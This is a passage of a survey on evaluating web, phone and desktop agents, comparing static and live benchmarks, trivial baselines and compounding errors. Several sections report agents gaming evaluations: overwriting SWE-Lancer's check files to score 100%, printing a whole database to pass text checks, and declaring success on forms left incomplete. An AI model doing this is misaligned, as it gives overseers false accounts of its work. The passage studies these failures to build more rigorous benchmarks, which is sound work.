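Some agents work through tool calls instead of a screen. A tool call is the name of a function plus its arguments, such as a weather function with the arguments "Paris" and "celsius". The first version of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which UC Berkeley researchers launched in 2024, scored most calls by comparing them with a reference answer. Its software checked the function's name, then each argument against a list of accepted values.

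Comparing an agent's calls with recorded ones works well when a request has only one sensible call, but less well over several steps, because an agent can often reach the same result with different calls. A customer service agent, for example, might find an order by its number or by the customer's email address. The leaderboard's developers later added conversations with several turns, where the software also checks the resulting state.

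### Scoring the result instead

Interactive tests usually score an agent on its result, regardless of the actions it took. WebArena has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, each with its own criterion for success. In one task, the agent must find how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes, and the agent can find it through any sequence of actions. For tasks that change something, such as a post or a setting, the software can inspect the site afterwards.

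OSWorld does the same for desktop computers. Each of its 369 tasks comes with a script that prepares the machine and another that checks the outcome. Wang and colleagues describe a task in which the agent must reopen the last closed browser tab. Their agent sometimes pressed Ctrl+Shift+T and sometimes went through the history menu, which takes many more steps, but either route can pass. In other tasks, the agent failed because it changed the right setting but didn't press "Save", which a static test would have counted as one missed step.

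AndroidWorld runs apps on an emulated phone and checks the phone's state, such as whether the calendar now contains the right event. In tau-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. When the conversation ends, the benchmark compares the company's database with what it should contain if the agent handled the request correctly. If the customer needed information, it also checks the agent's replies.

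Checking the result is harder on a live website, because researchers can't inspect the site's database. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks for key nodes, which are points that every valid route has to pass through. One task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes. The agent can filter by genre and then sort by popularity, sort first, or start from a search engine. The software checks only that the agent reached the right page and applied both settings, mostly by reading the page's address.

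Pan and colleagues found that reaching the last key node was enough to show success in only 46 of their 104 test tasks. In the others, an agent could reach it without having done everything the task required, so the earlier key nodes have to be checked too.

### One jacket, two orders

Suppose the task is to put the cheapest waterproof jacket in size M into the basket. The person in the recording took six steps: they opened the jackets page, ticked "waterproof", ticked "M", sorted by price, opened the first jacket, and pressed "add to basket". Ticking "M" before "waterproof" would have worked just as well.

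Three agents attempt this task. The first does exactly what the person did. The second chooses the size first but otherwise does the same. The third follows the recorded order but ticks "L" instead of "M".

| Agent | Steps matched | Static result for the whole task | Static result with one mismatch forgiven | Result on the live site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the recording | 6 of 6 | Pass | Pass | Right jacket |
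| Chooses the size first | 5 of 6 | Fail | Pass | Right jacket |
| Chooses size L | 5 of 6 | Fail | Pass | Wrong size |

The agent that chooses the size first is marked wrong only at step two. At step three, the recorded page already shows "waterproof" ticked, so the agent ticks "M" and matches the recording again. The agent that chooses "L" is marked wrong only at step three, because the next recorded page shows "M" ticked regardless of the agent's choice.

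The static test gives these two agents the same score in every column, although one always succeeds and the other always fails. Allowing one mismatch doesn't distinguish them, because it excuses both the harmless change of order and the mistake that causes the failure.

A static test also can't show whether an agent detects its own mistakes. Agents rarely need this skill on recordings of people who did everything right. On the live site, the agent that ticked "L" might detect the wrong size in the basket and go back. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, an agent based on GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, detected that a phone number on the page was in the wrong format and proposed correcting it.

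Step accuracy can rise while an agent gets worse. *GUI-Libra* (2026) illustrates this with a step that has three possible actions: the recorded one, a valid alternative and a wrong one. Suppose an agent chooses them 50%, 45% and 5% of the time, and further training changes this to 60%, 0% and 40%. Its step accuracy rises from 50% to 60%, but its chance of choosing a valid action falls from 95% to 60%. *GUI-Libra* adds that an agent trained to prefer the recorded action may lose alternatives it needs to recover from mistakes.

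### Fifty tasks, then ninety

Zheng and colleagues tested several agents on recordings and on live websites. Their own agent, SeeAct, uses GPT-4V to describe the next action in words, then searches the page for the element that fits the description. In a second version, a person found the element. The other agents were a text-only GPT-4 and FLAN-T5-XL, a much smaller model trained on the Mind2Web recordings.

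The first version of the paper gives these results for 50 tasks.

| Agent | Whole recording matched | One mismatch forgiven | Completed on live sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-XL | 2% | 20% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 2% | 18% | 20% |
| SeeAct | 8% | 22% | 26% |
| SeeAct, with a person finding the element | 18% | 58% | 50% |

Every agent completed far more tasks on live sites than its strict static score suggests. The researchers attribute this to tasks that can be completed in several ways, only one of which was recorded.

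The agents also ranked differently on live sites. On single steps, FLAN-T5-XL matched 40 to 53% of recorded actions, depending on the test set, while GPT-4 matched 27 to 32%. On the live sites, GPT-4 completed ten tasks and FLAN-T5-XL completed nine.

The current version of the paper uses 90 tasks. GPT-4 completed 13.3% of them on live sites and FLAN-T5-XL completed 8.9%. The difference is only four tasks, so it's weak evidence that GPT-4 was the better web agent. But the results do show that FLAN-T5-XL's large lead in step accuracy didn't translate into a higher completion rate on live sites.

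Static scores with one mismatch forgiven are not a good substitute for live scores. They were close to the live scores in the 50-task results but not in the 90-task results, where FLAN-T5-XL scored 24.4%, almost three times its live result, and SeeAct scored 12.2%, about a third of its live result of 37.8%. With one mismatch forgiven, the static test ranked FLAN-T5-XL well above SeeAct, but SeeAct completed 34 tasks on the live sites and FLAN-T5-XL completed eight.

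The jacket example suggests a reason. SeeAct's mismatches may often have been valid alternatives, while FLAN-T5-XL's were more often real mistakes whose consequences did not appear in the recording. FLAN-T5-XL had also learned from saved copies of pages, so changes to the live sites may have reduced its performance more.

Sager and colleagues write that Zheng and colleagues' agent improved from 12% to 36% when tested online. Neither the first preprint nor the current one gives that pair of figures, so they may come from another version. The closest figures in the current preprint are 12.2% and 37.8%. If Sager and colleagues used these, their 12% comes from a scoring method that allows one mismatch with the recorded actions, unlike the strict score of 3.3% mentioned earlier.

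### MindAct a year later

Pan and colleagues made a similar comparison of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and MindAct on 40 Mind2Web tasks. The Mind2Web team had trained MindAct on the dataset's recordings in 2023. Like FLAN-T5-XL in SeeAct's comparison, MindAct uses a two-stage method in which a small model first picks out likely page elements.

| Agent | Steps matched | Whole recording matched | Completed on live sites | Key nodes reached on live sites |
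|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 44.3% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4 | 28.4% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 41.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.5% | 2.5% | 10.0% | 35.4% |

MindAct scored highest on both static measures and lowest on both live ones. It completed only three tasks, and each of the others completed only four. The gap in key nodes is much larger, so it is better evidence that MindAct had lost its lead.

Two differences besides the closed loop could have caused the change. The static test checked actions while the live test checked key nodes, and the websites had changed since the recordings. When Pan and colleagues reviewed 780 Mind2Web tasks after a year, 96 (12%) no longer worked. They removed these tasks, but pages can look different even where a task still works, and MindAct had learned from the old pages.

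Whole-task success on a recording is a lower bound on live success only while the website stays the same. MindAct matched the whole recording in four tasks but completed only three on the live sites. Changes to the sites may explain the drop, though a difference of one task could be chance.

### Newer agents

Both comparisons used models that are now several generations old, so their success rates are weak evidence of how current agents perform. Readers can also compare static and interactive results using some papers from 2025 and 2026.

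Wang and colleagues built AgentNetBench, a static test with 100 tasks on Windows and macOS, and report that it ranks agents much as OSWorld does. The table compares the five models that have results on both tests, with OSWorld runs limited to 15 steps per task.

| Model | Steps matched on AgentNetBench | Tasks completed on OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 64.8% | 3.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 67.0% | 4.4% |
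| OpenAI CUA | 73.1% | 26.0% |
| OpenCUA-7B | 75.2% | 24.3% |
| OpenCUA-32B | 79.1% | 29.7% |

The rank correlation is 0.9, since only OpenAI CUA and OpenCUA-7B swap ranks. Wang and colleagues explain that their OpenCUA models have an advantage on AgentNetBench because the models were trained on similar tasks and the same set of actions.

The static scores themselves are much less informative than the order in which they rank the agents. Qwen2.5-VL-72B matches two thirds of the recorded actions but completes fewer than one task in twenty. OpenAI CUA's match rate is only 6 percentage points higher, yet it completes six times as many tasks. Static scoring doesn't account for all of this contrast, because the two tests use different tasks and operating systems (OSWorld runs on Ubuntu).

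Part of the gap may come from how agents handle ending the task, a rare but important action. OpenAI CUA ended tasks correctly in 80% of cases and Qwen2.5-VL-72B in 51%. Aguvis-7B, an older agent, never did, but it still matched 52% of steps overall because each task has only one final step. Sager and colleagues recommend that tests require agents to stop deliberately, and *ElderBench* has this requirement.

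For phone agents, Qu and colleagues compare average step accuracy on their five static tests with success on AndroidWorld.

| Model | Steps matched | Tasks completed on AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 56.7% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 60.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 52.0% |
| UI-Venus-Navi-72B | 74.1% | 65.9% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 65.5% | 66.4% |
| GUI-Owl-32B | 71.0% | 67.0% |

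Step accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.66 with AndroidWorld success and accounts for 48% of its variation. The static tests separate the three strongest models from the three weakest but don't reliably rank the models within each group. Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking matches slightly fewer recorded steps than Qwen2.5-VL-3B but completes four times as many AndroidWorld tasks. As with OSWorld, the static and interactive tests use different tasks, and two of the static tests consist of Chinese apps.

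Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it acts, which may be one reason its static score is so low. Qu and colleagues found that reasoning made models' choices more varied. With one attempt per step, models often matched fewer recorded actions when they reasoned than when they didn't, but with eight attempts they matched more. An interactive test penalizes such variety less, because an agent can often try something else after an unhelpful tap.

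*UItron* (2025) reports that the same models consistently scored higher in live Chinese phone apps than on recordings. The paper attributes this to the agent's room to explore and recover from its errors on a live phone. However, limiting the live test to 86 tasks that could be completed online, without login problems, may have made it easier.

### Different steps, similar success

In most of these comparisons, the static test, unlike the interactive one, accepts only the recorded action and restores the recorded screen after a mistake. Shahnovsky and Dror (2026), in *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents*, examined matching against recorded actions without restoring the screen. They recorded their own solutions to 794 WebArena tasks, let two agents attempt the tasks on the working sites, and used a language model to judge which of the human steps each agent had carried out.

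Both agents used the same language model. One chose each action after looking at the current page, while the other wrote a complete plan before it began. The step-by-step agent carried out 82% of the human steps and completed 38.4% of the tasks. The planning agent carried out only 58% of the human steps but completed nearly as many tasks (36.3%).

The planning agent carried out only 63% of the human steps even in the tasks it completed, so many of those steps were unnecessary or replaceable. The success rates may be unreliable, because both overall rates are far higher than the rates the paper lists for any single website, which is impossible for an average.

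### Making static tests less strict

Accepting several actions at each step, as AgentNetBench does, reduces false failures. In the jacket task, a person would mark both "waterproof" and "M" as correct at step two. The agent that chooses the size first would then match all six steps, while the agent that chooses "L" would still match five. But somebody has to think of every valid action in advance.

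In *ElderBench*, people instead record several routes through the same task. Software merges the recordings into a graph by matching the screens they share, with screens as points and actions as links. An agent passes if its actions lead to the end of the graph and it then declares the task finished. It can combine the start of one person's route with the end of another's, but it fails if it finds a route that isn't in the graph.

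Qu and colleagues keep the recorded screens but change the history. If the agent's action matches the person's, the history for later steps includes the agent's action and reasoning. Otherwise, it includes the person's action as usual. The researchers call this semi-online evaluation, though the agent's actions never change the screen.

On the six models in the AndroidWorld comparison, this raised the rank correlation from 0.66 to 0.77. The improvement depends on the semi-online score of one model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, which the paper gives as 57.7% in this comparison but 54.8% in another table. With the lower figure, the correlation is again 0.66, so the benefit is uncertain.

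None of these methods lets an agent's mistake lead to a new screen. *ElderBench* comes closest, because an agent can move between recorded routes, but its graph contains only screens that people reached while completing the task.

### What static tests are still used for

Static tests remain common. In October 2026, *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* used two sets of recorded phone tasks, AndroidControl and AITZ, alongside an interactive test. Qu and colleagues' toolkit includes both sets and three more: GUI Odyssey, for tasks that involve several apps, and CAGUI and HyperTrack, for Chinese apps. *ElderBench*, from September 2026, is a new static test. Its creators wanted results that other researchers could reproduce, which is difficult with real apps because accounts, content and login rules keep changing.

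A static test is most useful when researchers compare versions of one model. Qu and colleagues trained versions of a model on 16 to 13,555 recorded tasks and found that step accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the number of tasks doubled. They also compared imitation with reinforcement learning, in which the model proposes several actions and receives a reward for good ones. Reinforcement learning did better, especially on apps missing from the training data. Testing every version interactively would have taken far more work.

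That experiment rewarded the model for matching the recorded action, which is also what the test measured. Reinforcement learning produced better matches on unfamiliar apps, but this does not show that the model completed more tasks.

Static scores can also show which skill an agent lacks, such as typing the right text or knowing when to stop. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) notes that single-step tests suit models trained on recordings, but uses AndroidWorld to measure whether its agent can finish long tasks. Sager and colleagues recommend reporting step accuracy as a reproducible approximation and, where possible, live success with the date of the test.

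### The direction of the error

Driving researchers lost confidence in open-loop tests mainly because the scores overstated how well planners drove. A planner without cameras could match a leading system's open-loop scores. In the best-known result for web agents, recordings instead understated performance. SeeAct did very poorly on recordings but completed more than a third of the tasks on live sites.

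Much of this difference comes from the scoring rule. Displacement error increases gradually as a plan moves away from the recorded path, so a planner that chooses a valid alternative loses only some of its score. An agent that has to match a whole recording fails the entire task if it takes one valid alternative action. Most good planners would also fail a driving test that required them to stay within half a metre of the human driver's path for a whole journey.

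Step accuracy is a closer counterpart to displacement error, and it can be much higher than the task success rate, as Qwen2.5-VL-72B's results show. Part of that gap arises because an agent has many chances to fail during a long task.

In both driving and agent tests, models that score well against recorded actions can lose their lead when their own actions determine what happens next. In Dauner and colleagues' comparison on nuPlan, the planner that best predicted human driving drove the worst. FLAN-T5-XL and MindAct, both trained on Mind2Web, led their rivals in step accuracy but lost that lead on live sites, and OpenCUA-7B lost a much smaller lead over OpenAI CUA. Comparing agents on recorded actions is therefore least reliable when only one of them was trained on the benchmark's own recordings.

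## Shortcuts and trivial baselines in agent tests

AD-MLP, a small network with no camera input, scored well on nuScenes, which showed that a good score there requires little vision. The equivalent software agent would score well on recorded screens without seeing them. Researchers have rarely tested such an agent, so it is largely unknown whether static agent tests have the same flaw. Interactive tests have been examined more closely, and on some of them, agents that did nothing or only used a search engine scored surprisingly high.

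### Guessing the most common action

*META-GUI* (2022), a static test of phone agents, is one of the few to include such baselines. A user makes requests in a conversation, such as asking for a hotel, and the agent must predict the taps, swipes and typing that a person recorded in response. One baseline ignores its input and always gives the most frequent answer. The table compares it with BERT, a language model that receives the conversation and the text on the screen but no image.

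| Method | Action type correct | Whole action correct | All actions in a turn correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 14.0% | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Most frequent answer | 53.7% | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| BERT, text only | 87.5% | 78.4% | 52.1% |
| BERT with screenshots | 88.4% | 80.5% | 54.0% |
| BERT with screenshots, past actions and past screens | 90.8% | 82.7% | 56.9% |

The most frequent action in this dataset is a tap, so a policy that always taps gets the action type right more than half the time. But a tap also needs a target, and the average screen has about 24 items, so this baseline rarely gets both the type and the target right. On nuScenes, by contrast, a policy that drives straight at constant speed has a fairly low error.

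Action-type accuracy should be reported with this baseline on other tests too. According to *Don't Act Blindly* (2026), taps make up about 62% of the actions in the AndroidControl test setting where the agent receives only the goal of the task. *GoClick* (2026) reports 56 to 61% for AndroidControl and two similar datasets, counting long presses as taps. *GUI-Libra* states that models can often infer the type of action from language and general knowledge, but that finding the right place on the screen is harder.

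Scrolling is the easiest action to guess because it needs a direction but no exact target. In *META-GUI*, always guessing the most frequent swipe direction is correct 89.3% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best model. AndroidControl may have a similar bias. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) measured how often a model got the details of an action right once it had chosen the right type. Describing each step to the model raised this figure from 76.2% to 85.6% for taps, but only from 90.6% to 91.0% for scrolls. The description would add little if most scrolls go the same way. Testing a baseline that always scrolls in the most common direction would show whether they do.

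### Agents without screenshots

BERT scores 78.4% without the screen image, but it still receives the text of the buttons and fields on the screen, so it is not equivalent to a driving model that cannot see the road. Its score shows that the image adds little to this text.

Other agents can also use a web page's underlying code instead of the image. *A data-driven approach for learning to control computers* (2022) found that removing the image affected its agent less than removing some other inputs. The agent ran on MiniWoB++, a set of small web tasks whose code contains nearly everything visible on the page. The paper notes that this would not hold for computer use in general.

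*Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) used pages from Mind2Web to test what agents do when the screenshot and the code disagree. The models could read text almost perfectly from a screenshot alone, but when the code gave a different value, every model tended to report the code's value. For icons and button types, capable models relied mostly on the image.

Given a false speed reading, VAD similarly followed the number and made little use of the images. An ordinary benchmark would not show the problem here either, because the code and the screen usually match. The experiment tests how the models interpret a page, so it does not show how many tasks they would fail as a result.

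### What past actions add

In a static test, the list of the person's previous actions is the closest thing to a car's recorded motion. Three studies measured how much this list helps on AITW, a collection of recorded phone tasks.

*You Only Look at Screens* (2023) found that a list of past actions made almost no difference to its agent, which scored 74.3% with the list and 73.8% without it. In *Less is More* (2025), adding four past actions to the current screen raised step accuracy from 62.5% to 66.0%. *CoCo-Agent* (2024) reports that past actions added 5.6 points on one part of the dataset, slightly less than the 5.8 points added by a text description of the screen's layout.

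These effects are small compared with that of ego state, which cut VAD's error by 70%, although the measures differ. However, all three agents also received the current screen, which often shows what the person has already done. For example, a form with "Zurich" in the first field shows the last action without any list. The studies therefore measure how much the list adds to the screen, not how well an agent would score with the list alone.

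The direct equivalent of Ego-MLP for agents would receive the instruction and the past actions, but no image, screen text or page code. It would be easy to build, because researchers could train an existing agent with the missing inputs blanked and score it on the same recordings. Until they report such scores for the main static tests, it will be unclear whether the driving result also holds for agents.

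### Why repeating the last action works less well

A driving recording contains several positions or steering angles per second, and a car's motion can't change much between them. An agent recording usually has one entry per meaningful action, and after each action the page has often changed and the person needs something else on it.

The flight booking described earlier consists of two text entries followed by six clicks. A policy that repeats the previous action type is right at six of the seven steps after the first, but one that repeats the whole action is never right, because each step has a new target or new text. Raw desktop recordings, before software merges their mouse movements into single actions, would be much easier to predict by repeating the previous action.

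Repeating the previous action can still match the recorded steps when the same action is needed several times in a row, such as scrolling down a list or clicking a calendar's next-month arrow. If a person scrolls five times and then taps a result, a policy that repeats the previous action matches four of the five later steps. On a live page it would keep scrolling, just as the copycat car would keep waiting at the red light.

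Form filling offers a different shortcut. Someone who has just typed a flight's origin will probably type the destination next, and both are in the instruction. In *META-GUI*, the text-only BERT reproduced 93.6% of typed entries exactly, and adding screenshots lowered this slightly to 93.0%. *MobileA3gent* (2025) also found high typing accuracy on AndroidControl and attributes it to language comprehension. Copying the right words from a request is useful, but a high typing score isn't evidence that an agent can use a screen.

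Copying past actions can also do harm in live use. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small language models that had just made a failed tool call. With the failed call and its error in their context, the models became more likely to repeat the call. The correct call also became more likely, because it often differs from the failed one by only one argument, but its increase was much smaller. On average, the log-probability gap between the two calls shifted by 13.1 in favour of the failed call, a factor of about 500,000 in their relative probability. Static tests are poorly suited to finding this fault because their histories normally contain a person's successful actions.

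### Navigation without vision

The result closest to AD-MLP's comes from agents that move through simulated homes. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018) removed the inputs of such agents one at a time in *Shifting the Baseline*. In one test, the agent receives an instruction such as "walk past the bar and turn right" and views built from photographs of real homes. It succeeds if it ends up near the target.

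They trained each version in two ways. In one, the agent always followed the correct route during training, as in plain imitation. In the other, it followed its own choices and learned which action would have led back to the shortest path, much as in DAgger. The table gives success rates in homes not in the training data.

| Input | Trained on correct routes | Trained on its own routes |
|---|---|---|
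| Previous action only | 17.1% | 3.2% |
| Previous action and images | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Previous action and instruction | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| All three | 19.6% | 21.8% |

With the first kind of training, an agent that received only its previous action and a list of available moves came within 2.5 points of the full model's score. It did slightly better than a fixed rule of walking up to five steps in a random direction, which succeeded 16.3% of the time. Removing the images from the full model improved its score.

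With the second kind, the full model beat every reduced version by at least 7.9 points. Thomason and colleagues suggest that exploring more during training helped the model connect the instructions with the images. A strong blind baseline can therefore mean that the full model has learned to use its images poorly, even if they contain useful information.

Guessing worked less well on longer routes. In another of their tests, agents that started ten actions from the target ended 0.89 metres away when given only their previous action and 0.97 metres away when given all inputs. When they started 50 actions away, the agents with all inputs ended closer, at 8.83 metres compared with 9.56. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (2020) later tested longer routes with smaller movements. Its full model reached the goal on 20% of routes in unfamiliar buildings, and a version without the instruction still reached it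 on 17%, only three percentage points fewer.

These agents chose their own actions, which means the shortcuts worked even in closed-loop tests. The results may not carry over to websites, which have no equivalent of walking straight ahead, but they show that interactive tests also need trivial baselines.

### The agent that did nothing

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran a trivial baseline on tau-bench, a customer-service test, using an agent that returns empty replies. Some of the test's requests are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct outcome for these requests is an unchanged database, so the agent achieves it by doing nothing.

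An agent that does nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. In the retail part, only 6% of tasks are impossible requests, so the do-nothing agent passes far fewer there. Similarly, a car that ignored its sensors came within five points of two camera-based planners on ten Bench2Drive routes.

The 38% does not mean that the GPT-4o agent was incapable. Suppose 38 of 100 tasks are impossible. One agent passes 30 of the impossible tasks and 5 of the other 62, while a second passes 5 of the impossible tasks and 30 of the others. Both score 35%. The second can do far more for customers, but it also makes changes it should have refused. Reporting scores separately for possible and impossible tasks would distinguish the two agents.

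Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could pass a few tau-bench tasks by printing the whole database, because the scoring software only checked whether the reply contained the right text. Doing nothing and printing everything could together inflate a score on the airline tasks by 40 points. They tested the version available in 2025, and the tasks may have changed since then. A newer score is hard to interpret without the do-nothing agent's score on the same version.

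WebArena had a smaller problem of this kind. The language model that graded replies accepted empty ones for tasks with no valid answer. It also accepted 53 minutes as the travel time from MIT to the airport via Harvard, when the correct answer was 63. Such errors raised WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

### Half of WebVoyager with a search engine

WebVoyager is a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, and several companies have used it when announcing new web agents. *An Illusion of Progress?* tested how many of these tasks require using a website at all. The paper's simple agent wrote a Google query, opened one of the results and only looked for the answer on that page. It solved 51 of 100 sampled tasks.

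The same agent solved 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web, the paper's own benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live sites. It solved almost half of the easy tasks, which take a person up to five steps, but only 3% of those that take eleven or more.

A search engine is a sensible way to find a fact, and a user might prefer that an agent use one. This is a problem only when readers take the agent's score as evidence that it can operate filters, calendars and forms. For the main comparison on Online-Mind2Web, the researchers therefore told agents not to use Google, and people judged every run.

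The table compares these results with published WebVoyager scores listed in *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026). Operator is OpenAI's browser agent.

| Agent | Published score on WebVoyager | Score on Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% |
| Browser Use | 89% | 30.0% |
| Operator | 87% | 61.3% |

Browser Use scored two percentage points higher than Operator on WebVoyager but 31 points lower on Online-Mind2Web. SeeAct, an older agent from early 2024, scored 30.7% on Online-Mind2Web, slightly higher than Browser Use.

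Lenient automatic judges explain only part of these drops. WebVoyager's own judge is a language model that receives the screenshots and the agent's final reply. With GPT-4o, its verdicts matched human verdicts on about 74% of runs, and it often passed agents that described results they had not achieved. But a lenient automatic judge can't explain Agent-E's 45-point drop, because people graded its WebVoyager runs. Harder tasks and the ban on Google probably account for much of that drop.

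### Unclear success on WebVoyager

People can also disagree about whether an agent has completed a WebVoyager task. Akkil and colleagues had two annotators review all 643 tasks. One task is to "book" a highly rated hotel in Paris, although its author only wanted the agent to find one. Another is to search for the latest preprints on quantum computing. Some graders would pass an agent that only runs the search, while others would expect it to name a paper. The annotators judged that models could answer about 15% of the tasks from memory or with a simple search.

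Developers have also handled outdated tasks differently. The Browser Use team removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them just difficult. If the agent had failed all 55, its success rate would have been about 81% instead of 89%. The developers of Skyvern, another agent, changed a task to ask for a recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five, which is easier to find.

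The Browser Use team also had people check only the runs that its automatic judge had not passed. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, and the judge is wrong about a fifth of the successes and a fifth of the failures. The judge passes 48 real successes and 8 failures, for a score of 56%. If people review only the 44 runs it rejected, they add back the 12 successes it missed but leave in the 8 failures it passed, so the score rises to 68%.

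Akkil and colleagues rewrote the benchmark with a named website for each task, dates that move forward automatically, and written success criteria. Their two graders agreed on 95.9% of results. Operator scored 68.6%, compared with the 87% OpenAI published. Some of this difference arises because the researchers replaced easy tasks and counted answers from the wrong website as failures.

### WebVoyager-Static

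In October 2026, *Mage-VL-Cowork*, from a Microsoft team, introduced another version of the benchmark, WebVoyager-Static, which contains working copies of all 15 websites with fixed content. Despite its name, WebVoyager-Static is interactive, because clicks change the page.

Besides checking the final screenshot, the scoring software verifies that the agent opened the necessary pages and used the required controls, then compares its answer and the website's database with the correct result. Five models with published scores on the live sites did much worse.

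| Model | Published live score | WebVoyager-Static | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fara1.5-4B | 80.8% | 68.0% | −12.8 |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2% | 46.8% | −31.4 |
| MolmoWeb-4B | 75.2% | 42.6% | −32.6 |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 74.1% | 47.1% | −27.0 |
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 40.4% | −33.1 |

The live scores span 7.3 points, and the new scores span 27.6. Fara1.5-4B's lead over the next model grew from under 3 points to 21. The rank correlation between the two sets is 0.70, so the new test changed the gaps between the models' scores more than their order.

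The Microsoft team examined the runs and found three common failures that the usual judge passed. Some agents answered from memory or a search result without opening the page that contained the evidence. Others typed a keyword but didn't set the date, price or sorting filters. A third group filled in a form and declared success, although the database showed an empty basket or no booking. The judge was more likely to miss these mistakes because its instructions told it to "choose to believe the content" of the agent's reply.

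The drops are large, but they don't measure judging error alone. The live scores come from the models' own developers, who ran the models on different versions of the websites and possibly with other settings. The copied sites could also contain faults, but they should otherwise be easier than the live sites because they have no bot checks or access blocks. The stricter rules also change what counts as success, because a correct answer from memory now fails. To isolate the judge's effect, researchers would have to grade the same runs under both sets of rules and report both totals.

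### Three safeguards

An agent's score should be reported with trivial baselines, tests with inputs removed and a check of the final state. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting the results of a trivial agent, and give an example for BIRD, a test of database queries on which an agent that does nothing scores 0%. The right baseline depends on the test. It should be always choosing the most common action for a static phone test, a model without a browser for a question-answering test, and the search-only agent for a test on live websites.

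A test that removes an input to see whether agents rely on it needs a control task, as *CogArena* (2026) shows. In this benchmark, agents take part in psychology experiments on web pages. Removing the screenshots lowered scores by 43% on a visual recognition task that depends on images, but also by 49% on a task about spotting phishing, where the page text contained everything the agent had to judge. The agents may have used the screenshots mainly to navigate the page. Without the phishing task, the first drop would have looked like proof that they were examining the images.

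Checks of the final state can be wrong. In OSWorld's browser tasks, changes to websites broke the check or the task in 13 of 46 cases, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could overwrite the files that check its work and score 100% without solving anything. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend making those files inaccessible to the agent, and also checking parts of the system that the agent should not have changed.

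Test designers can also make guessing less likely to succeed. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), Chung, Byun and colleagues built ten websites on which each task has exactly one correct item. Many tasks include distractors that look the same in the search results and differ only on their own pages, for example in the seller or delivery terms. With three such distractors, an agent that picks from the list without opening anything is right a quarter of the time. The researchers also turned off outside search and recorded which item each agent examined last before its final action. Three small agents found the right item in 43 to 49% of tasks but completed only 34 to 37%, a gap that a final-state check alone would not have revealed.

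## Whether errors accumulate in long agent tasks

In a static test, the agent sees the next recorded screen whatever it does, so a wrong action affects only one step. In real use, a wrong action can make the whole task fail, and a longer task gives the agent more chances to make a mistake. How quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer depends on how many mistakes the agent repairs and on whether one mistake makes the next more likely.

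### The chance of getting every step right

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a task has T steps, the simplest estimate of its chance of completing the task is pᵀ. This gives 35% for ten steps at 0.9 accuracy and 37% for a hundred steps at 0.99.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the length of task that an agent completes with probability s:

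H = ln(s) / ln(p).

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps without an error. At 99% accuracy per step, the same chance holds for a task of about 69 steps, and at 99.9% for about 693. An improvement from 98% to 99% would look minor in a test of single steps, but it doubles this task length from about 34 steps to 69. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is.

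The formula assumes that p is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Step accuracy from a static test is a poor estimate of p because the test counts valid alternatives as mistakes.

The formula can be far off even for a static test, where mistakes don't affect later steps. The Mind2Web model that matched 52.0% of recorded steps would match only 0.8% of whole tasks if every task had the average 7.3 steps and every step were equally hard. It actually matched 5.2%, because correct steps cluster in the shorter or easier tasks. Similarly, an agent that gets 99% of steps right on half of its tasks and 81% on the other half has an average accuracy of 90%, but it completes 51% of ten-step tasks rather than the 35% given by the formula.

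### Repaired mistakes

Suppose an agent notices and repairs a mistake with probability r, and otherwise fails the task. Each step then goes well with probability p + (1 − p)r, and the chance of success is

(p + (1 − p)r)ᵀ.

If an agent gets each step right with probability p = 0.9 and repairs each mistake with probability r = 0.5, it gets past 95% of steps and completes 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of ten-step tasks. It would complete the same share if it made half as many mistakes and repaired none of them.

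A repaired mistake can still do harm if it remains in the agent's history and makes later mistakes more likely. Suppose accuracy drops from 90% to 80% after the first mistake, while the agent still repairs half. From then on it gets past 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 90% of steps. Its chance of completing ten steps is the chance of making no mistake, plus the chance of making a first mistake at any of the ten steps, repairing it and getting past the other nine:

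0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9⁹ = 54%.

| Assumption | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every mistake ends the task | 35% | 0.5% |
| The agent repairs half of its mistakes | 60% | 7.7% |
| The same, but accuracy drops to 80% after the first mistake | 54% | 1.9% |

The drop in accuracy removes about a quarter of the agent's gain from repairs over ten steps and about four fifths over fifty. Repairs also take extra actions, so an agent that would have finished a little later can fail a test with a tight step limit.

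### A running sum

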